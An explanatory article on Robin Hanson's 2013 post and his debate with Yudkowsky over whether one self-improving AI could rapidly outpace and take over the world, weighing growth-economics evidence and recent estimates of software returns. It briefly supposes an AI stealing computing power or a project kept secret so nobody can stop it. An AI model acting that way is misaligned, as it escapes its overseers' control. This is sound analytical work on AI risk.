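# Robin Hanson's "Foom Debate, Again" (2013) and the dispute over a local intelligence explosion

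## What was the foom debate, and what prompted Hanson's post?

*Foom Debate, Again* is a short post that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published on his blog Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2013. Hanson argues that the history of economic growth gives little reason to expect "foom", a local jump in one AI's ability over hours to weeks that leaves it far more capable than everything else. The post continues a dispute that began in 2008 between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the safety of very capable AI.

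The idea behind foom is older than the word. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at every kind of intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

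Good's argument leaves open where the explosion happens. Growth could be distributed, with thousands of firms and laboratories each improving their machines a little, selling or copying or publishing what they find, and speeding up together. Or it could be local, with one project pulling away from the rest. Hanson later described the typical local scenario in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In that scenario, a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny by world standards finds a big innovation in software architecture and applies it to that system.

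Foom is a fast, local intelligence explosion, in which one project leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson doubted that this would happen, but he accepted that change could be fast. He expected "ems", software emulations of particular human brains that an employer could copy and run as workers, and he thought an economy of ems might double in size every few months.

### The 2008 debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias. They began the debate there in June and argued almost daily from mid-November to mid-December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. These posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

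Hanson opened the main part of the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools each help to improve the others. It sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

Hanson's closest real case to UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing in more detail than almost anyone, and he had skilled people working on using tools to improve tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as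 a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who finds UberTool hard to believe should believe in an AI that does the same thing.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He cared about how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. A better computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system doing the rewriting.

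Eliezer Yudkowsky was slow to set out the argument for a local intelligence explosion in full, so Hanson wrote a version for him. In Hanson's version, a machine can change all of its code and hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts.

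Yudkowsky replied that his own claim was about a threshold, which he later illustrated with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total collected grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, earnings are proportional to what is already there, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). An AI that improves itself closes a whole chain of such feedback loops. Yudkowsky thought a chain like that would nearly always either fizzle or run away. An optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) fizzles, because it can speed up its own code once and then has nothing left to improve. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

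Hanson answered that positive feedback is common but rarely produces a foom, because diminishing returns and other drags mute most loops. A loop has to be very strong to produce a foom, and he could not find the argument that this one would be. His complaint was fair, since Yudkowsky himself said that his view was strong enough only for loose, qualitative conclusions. He could say that things should speed up, but not by how much.

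Speed mattered less to Yudkowsky than the word "foom" suggests. He wrote in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

For all this, the two shared a good deal. Hanson wrote down seven points of agreement on 18 November 2008, in a post called "Setting the Stage":

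- Machine intelligence would bring change and danger on a scale with almost no precedent, and it deserves thought now.
- There are two feasible routes to it: emulating real human brains, or writing an AI by hand from a few big insights and many little ones.
- It will probably arrive within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly point to the next few decades.
- Many people say silly things on the subject, and ignoring them is wiser than believing the reverse.
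- Mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
- Long-run historical trends hint at the future, but only weakly.
- Somebody should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly", which for Yudkowsky was a matter of the goals it has and how it finally behaves.

They differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky hand-coding. By Hanson's account, they differed most over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky did not dispute this reading in the reply that the book prints; he objected only that the idea was Good's and not his. Both numbers are rough bounds, and neither man derived his from a model.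 Hanson said in 2011 that the chance was small but worth guarding against, and that he was glad to have people working on it.

### Jane Street, June 2011

After Yudkowsky had moved to a separate blog, LessWrong, he and Hanson argued the question again in person on 29 June 2011, at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended, and Hanson opposed, the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs.

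That is a weaker claim than foom. In Hanson's example, Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but came nowhere near taking over the world. A listener could expect the first movers in AI to do much better than Edinburgh, vote for the motion, and still think it far-fetched that one machine would take over.

The speakers began with the strong version. Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines its own new insights with published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson replied that the AI in the basement would have to outcompete the rest of the world, and he compared it to Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology on an island with a few helpers. He said that this makes good fiction, but that in history one place has very rarely gained so large a technical lead. They then spent much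 of the evening debating whether a mind's power comes mainly from its general design or, as Hanson held, from the many particular things it knows.

In audience votes, Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson led 33 to 32 after it. Hanson put his win in quotation marks when he wrote about the debate four days later. He thought the result probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually win such debates. He had similarly gained ground against another economist, Bryan Caplan, who led 42 to 10 before their debate and 25 to 20 after it.

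A simpler reason to discount the result is that twenty people who voted the first time did not vote the second time, while the margin moved by only six. A commenter pointed this out under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a LessWrong thread about the event. Yudkowsky's side lost thirteen votes and Hanson's lost seven, so neither speaker gained supporters on balance. If the debate changed minds, it mostly made people undecided, as Hanson told the audience they should be.

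### "Reference class tennis"

A comment that Yudkowsky left on LessWrong in June 2012 prompted the 2013 post. He was arguing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that developers could build powerful AI as a "tool". A tool AI shows its answer to a person, who then decides what to do, much as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky drew on experience with ordinary software, whose makers have often found ways to let people see why a program makes its recommendations. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to reason from, and then complained more generally about this way of arguing.

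The complaint is about forecasts based on comparison with past events. A builder can estimate how long a kitchen will take by looking up how long the last ten took, without thinking about the details of this one. Forecasters call this an outside view. The ten kitchens are the reference class, meaning the set of past events that the forecaster treats as similar. The method works well when everybody agrees on which events belong in that set.

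People disagree about what to compare advanced AI to. According to Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, and expects similarly steady benefits. Another writer, Perry Metzger, compares it to natural selection and expects a future as violent as nature. No agreed rule settles which comparison is right.

Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. It led Hanson to predict that many AIs would compete fiercely in the economy, with living standards sinking towards the bare minimum. Worse, Hanson supposedly found this outcome so inevitable, and so close to how things should be, that he saw no point in fighting it. Yudkowsky considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom a better partner in disagreement, since the two of them would describe a particular design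 and try to work out what it would do.

Later in the same thread, Yudkowsky named three signs of the game: there are many classes to choose from and each player has a different favourite; the new thing differs from all the old ones more than they differ from each other; and the player cites the class in a tone meant to end the discussion. The first two are real objections that anyone who forecasts AI from past cases has to answer. The third is a complaint about manners, and a forecaster who takes that tone may still have picked the right class.

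Hanson opened his post with a long quotation from the June comment and wrote that he did not accept it "as characterizing my position well". He denied claiming that one analogy was true and all others false, and he called the evidence from past growth "useful if weak". The 2008 record supports him. He had listed among the agreed points that historical trends are only weakly suggestive, and he had told Yudkowsky that he was open to other ways of conceiving the earlier transitions. But Yudkowsky had reason for the charge, because Hanson had said in "Setting the Stage" that he relied most heavily on ideas from the study of economic growth, and he repeatedly returned to farming and industry. Hanson's denial also addresses only how he reasons, not whether farming and industry resemble a self-improving AI closely enough for us to learn anything about one from them. He spends most of the post trying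 to show that they do.

### The post, the report and the ebook

Hanson's post appeared on 18 February 2013. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that contains his fullest answer to Hanson, followed on 29 April. In September, MIRI released the debate as a free ebook (MIRI, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!*, 2013). Hanson's post is chapter 60, Kaj Sotala's summary of the whole debate is chapter 61, and Yudkowsky's report is chapter 62.

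Hanson's post rebuts the June 2012 comment, but readers of the ebook can easily take the post for a reply to the report. The post and the report are almost side by side in the book's postscript, and in the report Yudkowsky repeats the tennis charge, including the joke that opens Hanson's post, about people taking their reference class and going home.

Yudkowsky does not cite the post in the report. The latest work by Hanson in his reference list is from 2008, although he thanks Hanson for comments on a draft. So if Hanson does not address one of the report's arguments in the post, that does not mean he conceded it.

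## Do past jumps in economic growth make foom unlikely?

Hanson makes his argument in a few paragraphs of the post and does not number its parts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Foom would make the world's overall ability to get things done grow much faster, suddenly and for good.
2. In the last few million years growth has jumped in this way three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry.
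3. Those cases are weak but useful evidence about a fourth. They suggest that such jumps are very rare, that each one spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that they came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.
4. Many dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the same period, yet growth has jumped only three times. An AI that can redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so it probably would not cause a foom.
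5. Anyone who thinks this factor is special should argue for it with concepts that a research community has already found useful on related problems. For growth in broad abilities, most of those concepts come from growth economics.

Hanson qualifies the fourth step by granting that self-redesign could matter more than the other factors if the tested concepts suggest it is unusually likely to cause a jump. His argument therefore allows for a fourth jump, but anyone who predicts one has to explain why self-redesign differs from the dozens of factors that caused no such jump.

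In his write-up of the Jane Street debate, Hanson argued that the first humans, farming and industry each sped up growth mainly because useful ideas then spread further and faster. He pointed out that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately allow more of them to live, but made the number that could live grow faster, and he thought the same was true of farming and industry. This explanation is less secure than the dates and growth rates. Hanson himself had written in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that nobody knows precisely how and why the Industrial Revolution arose.

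Hanson groups these events by their outcome, faster growth, while Yudkowsky groups events by their cause. He uses the term "optimization process" for anything that can find a very rare good design among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection does this slowly. He calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. He therefore compares self-improving AI to the start of natural selection and the arrival of humans.

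Farming is not on that list, though Yudkowsky called it a watershed in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his 2008 posts. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had done a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing. He was interested in farming because settled farmers traded regularly, which led to records of debts, and these records led to writing.

Hanson answers that nearly any growth process can be described as optimization, so the dispute depends on which changes count as "basic". He thinks economists who study growth are better placed to judge that than someone working with a new concept. But both men's lists include the arrival of humans, which is the awkward case for Hanson.

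### Three jumps from fifty factors

Hanson gives no exact count of past factors. Suppose, for illustration, that there were fifty. Three of them set off a jump, so a new factor about which we knew nothing else would have a 3 in 50, or 6%, chance of setting off another.

Hanson was right to call the evidence weak. The 6% figure depends on how many factors are counted. It would be 12.5% with 24 factors and 3% with a hundred, and Hanson offers no rule for deciding whether money, writing and printing are three factors or one. Even if fifty is right and we treat the factors as random draws, three hits in fifty gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% for the true rate.

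More importantly, the 6% chance covers distributed jumps as well as local ones, and we can't infer from the count of factors how often a jump is local. In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1%. To get from 6% to below 1%, he would have to assume that fewer than one jump in six is local.

The only part of the historical argument that bears on this is the claim that the gains from each jump were shared more equally than those from the last. Hanson is right about the direction. By his account, chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor make themselves useful enough to gain from human culture, while people who came late to farming or industry still gained a great deal. But a trend across three cases is weak evidence. In the earliest case one species took nearly all the gains, and one case in three is twice the highest rate compatible with Hanson's position.

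What past jumps imply about foom depends on whether other projects could copy a self-improving AI, as latecomers copied farmers, or would be as helpless as chimpanzees were to copy humans. Someone who expects copying can follow the trend and predict that the gains will spread even more widely next time, while someone who doesn't will see the arrival of humans as the only relevant precedent. Three past jumps can't show which view is right, but Hanson has other reasons for expecting the gains to spread.

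### Hanson's own forecast

Rare as past jumps are, Hanson expected another within about a century, and he had set out his forecast in June 2008.

The forecast relies on growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Using estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, Hanson found that output doubled about every 900 years for most of the last 7,000 years, and that growth then sped up until output was doubling about every 15 years. The blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) quotes his figure of roughly 225,000 years for the doubling time before farming.

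| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early humans | 2 million years ago | 225,000 years | not given |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next mode (2008 forecast) | within about a century | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

Econlib (2008) quoted Hanson's central prediction that if the next change resembled the last two, growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times, and the world economy would soon double every week to month. Hanson's blog post "Outside View of Singularity" added that the change would take "a few years at most". He wrote that the world was perhaps already overdue for it and would be substantially overdue in a century.

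"Overdue" makes more sense if we count doublings of the economy instead of years, since one era lasted two million years and another ten thousand. At the rates in the table, the economy doubled about nine times between the first humans and farming, and about eleven times between farming and industry. It has doubled at most thirteen times since then, and another century at the present rate would add six or seven more doublings.

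The ends of the range, 60 and 250, are the two speed-ups that Hanson had observed, not a margin of error. His doubling time does not quite follow from them. It should have been about three weeks to three months, which is fifteen years divided by 250 and by 60. His list of jumps also changed. "Outside View of Singularity" included the first animal brains, about 600 million years ago, but he left them out in 2013.

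Hanson argued in 2013 that any one new factor probably won't cause a jump in growth, but he also thought a new jump was likely within a century. These claims are consistent, because many factors can appear in a century and their small chances add up. But Hanson had ems (brain emulations) in mind as the cause of the next jump. Since he and Yudkowsky both expected thinking machines to transform growth, the rarity of past jumps does little to settle their disagreement, which is about whether one project would capture most of the gain.

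### A basement and a weekend

As Hanson describes it, Yudkowsky's claim is that a cheap AI in a basement, which nobody has noticed and which can do little at first, grows powerful enough in perhaps a weekend to take over the world. Is that description fair?

Hanson's February 2013 description of foom as happening in a basement over a weekend mostly matched what Yudkowsky had said. In a December 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", a range that includes a weekend. He had also used the image of a basement himself at Jane Street. But Hanson left out the two-year foom that Yudkowsky had allowed for.

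The scenario in Yudkowsky's later report is much broader. The project might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. It might succeed because its researchers had a new idea, or because somebody applied an unprecedented amount of computing power to methods that already worked. The time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence "might be months or years", or days, or seconds. Yudkowsky also set aside whether anybody would try to stop it.

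An intelligence explosion at Google may seem less absurd than one in a basement, but the wider scenario is also harder to distinguish from Hanson's. If self-improvement takes two years inside a large company, it is no faster than the change Hanson forecast for the whole world, and people outside the company have more time to notice and copy its work. In the report, Yudkowsky still expects the AI to end up far ahead, but he can no longer explain that lead by surprise alone.

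### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's reply to arguments from past growth is in section 2.1 of the report. He was responding to Hanson's 2008 posts, so some of the reply may not apply to what Hanson wrote in 2013.

He begins with the outside view, which good experiments support. Psychologists asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping, and the answers were too optimistic. When people first pictured where and how they would shop, their answers were even more optimistic. They would have done better to recall when they finished last year.

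In "Outside View of Singularity," Hanson applied this lesson to forecasts about AI. He warned that people who prefer to reason from details usually claim that their case is exceptional, as investors did in the dot-com boom, and told readers to expect such "excuses" about the next jump.

Yudkowsky objects that last year's shopping works as a guide because this year's is so similar. As in the 2012 thread, he thinks self-improving AI is too unlike the earlier cases, so the experiments give no reason to trust the method here. I think the complaint about the word "excuses" was deserved, because Hanson had not yet heard the objection it described.

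Hanson is more careful in the 2013 post. He no longer dismisses objections in advance, and he says no natural law requires the next jump to have the same causes or structure as earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also repeats his complaint about rival reference classes, now citing an online commenter who put the whole idea in the class "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of 0%. He says two people who disagree about causes can break the causes down and check them against evidence, but he doesn't know what they can do after choosing different reference classes. Hanson does offer a rule in the post, which is to prefer the categories that researchers have found useful. The rule favours growth economics over a list of failed prophecies, but it works only if the economists' categories cover minds that redesign themselves.

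Yudkowsky brings in the Lucas critique here, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A graph of this pattern is called a Phillips curve, and it seemed to show that governments could get more people into work by accepting more inflation.

But the pattern came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped in order to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. Lucas argued in 1976 that to predict what a new policy will do, a forecaster has to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

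In Yudkowsky's version, the mind doing the research changes. People with essentially the same kind of brain produced all recorded technological progress, so past growth rates may not hold once the minds doing research can become faster, larger or better designed.

He illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then become programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the engineers now think twice as fast, the next takes 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. If x is the research time the engineers have experienced, computer speed is e^x. For human engineers, x = t, where t is calendar time, so speed grows exponentially. For engineers running on the computers, dx/dt = e^x, which gives x = −log(c − t) for some constant c. Speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity at time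 c.

Yudkowsky does not accept this as a numerical forecast, since physical limits would intervene. He concludes only that progress should be faster than the old curve. He thinks Hanson's em forecasts are also too low, because they count extra workers but leave out better minds. Responding to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the omissions still make the estimates predictably too low.

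The critique does weaken the inference from dozens of past factors to one new one. All those factors have operated on much the same brains since humans arrived, which is a reason to treat a change in the brain itself as a different sort of factor. Hanson can hardly reject the critique as untested, because it comes from economics. But it shows only that an old pattern may break. If thousands of firms all had faster engineers, the old growth rates would be just as poor a guide to future growth, yet no single firm would have to pull ahead, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that one would.

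Yudkowsky's last objection is that Hanson's answers are too precise. He writes that nobody should be able to say that the next growth mode will double the economy in "between a month and a year". That range comes from Hanson's earlier work. Hanson's 2008 range was a week to a month, and the difference between the two lends some support to Yudkowsky's objection. Yudkowsky admits that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue. The objection is a good one against the 2008 forecast, but it doesn't apply to the 2013 post, where Hanson gives no doubling time.

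### Which ideas have been tested?

Hanson's warning about "unvetted" abstractions also goes back to 2008. In a December post he wrote that anyone can invent new concepts and theories, and that we find out whether they are useful by trying them on familiar problems. He thought we should rely on the ideas that pass this test when we turn to something remote. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. His main target was optimization power, Yudkowsky's measure of how well a process finds rare good designs. Sotala's summary of the debate reports Hanson's complaint that this concept rests on a handful of events, most of them so long ago that reliable information is hard to get.

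The same complaint applies to Hanson's three jumps. The statistician Olle Häggström made it in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), having read a private draft of Hanson's book about ems. He found the forecast of a fourth jump "not terribly convincing" because there were too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. This is a strong objection to forecasting a doubling time of a week to a month. It is less of a problem for the post, where Hanson claims only a weak prior, and it doesn't support Yudkowsky, who lists only two precedents himself.

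Häggström thought Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly in how they reason. Hanson prefers to find a trend and extend it, while Yudkowsky combines explanations of how things work to deduce something that nobody has seen before. Häggström was somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky through most of the book. He compared the dispute to climate scientists, who model mechanisms, arguing with deniers who focus on a single temperature series. But he called the comparison grossly unfair to Hanson, and even more unfair to climate science, whose models have been tested far better than Yudkowsky's.

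Häggström gave more credit to Hanson's argument about Engelbart. A word processor helps researchers write, and so helps them a little to build a better word processor, yet no explosion followed. Häggström suggested that this is because writing might be 2% of research, while the thinking that an AI could take over might be 90%. Eliminating the time spent writing would make research about 2% faster, while eliminating the time spent on that thinking would make it ten times faster. The remaining 10% would then limit further speedup, unless the AI could improve that part too. Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered this.

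Some readers of the 2013 post questioned whether growth economics has passed the test Hanson sets. One commenter thought that economic theory tends to predict foom, and that economists then adjust it ad hoc until it doesn't. A defender of the economists replied that knowing which assumptions to add is part of expertise. In physics, for example, standard equations run backwards give badly wrong estimates of the past unless physicists assume that entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, was once very low. The defender argued that since models foom easily and reality apparently does not, economists reasonably avoid the models that foom.

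That is a sensible way to model the past. But if economists set aside explosive models because no explosion has happened yet, the absence of explosions in the models they keep just reflects the historical record, including its three jumps, and is not separate evidence that no explosion will happen.

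## What does growth economics say about AI that improves itself?

In the 2013 post, Hanson told readers to take their concepts from growth economics. His late-1990s paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already used that field to model thinking machines. Output in the model depends on labour, general technology, ordinary computers and other capital. At first, computers only help people work. Once computers are cheap enough, investors also buy machines that can do a person's job, and the supply of workers can then grow as fast as demand.

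Hanson chose figures he considered conservative, including a computer price that halves every two years. With these figures, the economy grows 4.3% a year before machines replace workers and 45% a year afterwards, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Raising the weights on labour and capital by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Reserving some jobs for people slows growth, but only to a doubling every 27 months.

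The machines in this version add labour but don't speed up research. Computers get cheaper at the same rate whoever designs them. Hanson also tried a "learning by doing" variation, in which technology improves as the economy gains experience. Human labour starts with a weight of 0.25. If machines take over enough work to cut that to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, diminishing returns disappear and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson set this variation aside to stay conservative.

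So Hanson had derived an explosion from growth economics about fifteen years before he recommended the subject to people who believed in one. But his explosion was in the whole world economy, and no project pulled far ahead of the others.

### More minds or better minds

Yudkowsky's complaint that Hanson counted extra workers but not better minds applies to this model too. Hanson's reply to the draft was fair, but he didn't say how much the missing factors matter.

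Yudkowsky thought better-designed minds mattered most, then larger and faster minds, and extra minds least. A hundred people working for one year can't usually do what ten people do in ten years, and no number of chimpanzees can do the work of a human scientist. Software design can also matter more than raw computing power. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but did only about a fifth as many operations per second. Yudkowsky admitted to "considerable handwaving" in all this, and he gave no figure for what a better design is worth.

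Yudkowsky wanted to know the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k new ones, and a reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If the same k had come from neutrons released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of self-improvement likewise depends on the delay before each reinvestment as well as the return.

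Yudkowsky described three cases for AI:

- With k below 1, each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one copy, and self-improvement fizzles.
- With k slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains for centuries and grown at a fairly steady rate. No single AI contributes more than a sliver of progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
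- With k far above 1, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, and has no need to wait for new chip factories. This is foom.

He offered evidence from evolution for the third case. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce.

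Yudkowsky came closest to a calculation in his Moore's law example, in which engineers running on their own chips finish every doubling within a total of 36 months. That total assumes the engineers keep their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they speed up continuously, the total is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Neither figure accounts for growth in the number of engineers, though by Yudkowsky's own account Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. If keeping Moore's law steady took ever more engineers, a fixed team that only gets faster will progress more slowly than he calculated.

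### The idea-production equation

Economists have a standard way to allow for this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from the usual equation, which in its simplest form is:

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of software and S is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

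While people do the research, S grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AIs do it on fixed hardware, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers that can run, so S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ > β. Economists write this condition as r = λ/β > 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles.

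Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and software progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.8, they take 14.3 and 17 months, and progress slows down.

Yudkowsky's 36-month series is the extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. For computer chips, this exaggeration changes the result little. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite estimates of r of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for AI chips, though they warn that these may be too high. At r = 5, the series adds up to 42 months instead of 36, if we ignore the time it takes to build factories. Software needs no factories, so most recent work focuses on whether r for software is above 1.

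### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises such estimates for several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill extended them to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an overall estimate. The ranges below come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

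| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, hardware growing | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software, hardware fixed | none given | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software after automation of research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
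| Efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of these central estimates are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The figure for language models is the most relevant and looks the most favourable to an explosion, but Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research input and progress are very imperfect. Eth and Davidson reach 1–4 partly by allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after training, each of which they guess might double r. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of continued acceleration at about 60%.

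Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees also appears in economics. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and an explosion requires two things. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough, because a fixed stock of computers is spread over more tasks as AI takes them over.

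Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. This counts against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's ranking, because on these estimates AI will probably run short of labour before it runs short of tasks it can do. But Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, so efficiency here includes part of what Yudkowsky meant by quality.

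### The dispute over computing power

Researchers made most past software discoveries while their computers were getting more powerful. If those discoveries depended on the new hardware, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%.

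In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power. Their baseline model suggests that it can do so easily. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier systems, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Their data were too limited to settle which model is right.

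Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But each increase in scale may also have made new discoveries easy to find, and that would stop if hardware were fixed. This is why Eth and Davidson cut their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on experiments and training, so its 49% includes no such cut and probably somewhat overstates the chance of an explosion.

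Even so, this research gives Hanson little evidence against an intelligence explosion in general. Economists using the kind of model he recommended find that one is about as likely as not once AI does most AI research, and they can say which measurements would change their minds.

### Acceleration without foom

Growth economics supports Hanson more on speed. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and without physical limits the whole series would finish in about 81 days. With Tadepalli's estimate of r = 1.07, each doubling is only about 4% shorter than the last, and the series takes nearly two years. Even with an infinite r, it would take two months. A foom over a weekend would need a first doubling of about a day, or minds whose research improves much faster than the software they run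 on. Yudkowsky might expect the second, but none of these estimates of r measures it.

Software could still improve quickly if r were below 1. With r = 0.7 and the same first month, it would improve about 30-fold in just under a year before slowing down.

None of this shows where the growth happens. A can stand for one company's software or the best software that anyone sells or publishes, and S can stand for one company's researchers or the whole industry's. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about output in their model, which can represent world GDP or the revenue of a single firm. Hanson could accept an r of 3 and still expect the gains to spread among many firms.

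### Has AI started to improve itself?

Hanson thought old concepts should guide thinking about AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". There was little sign of such self-growth in 2013, but by late 2026 AI developers were publishing figures on it.

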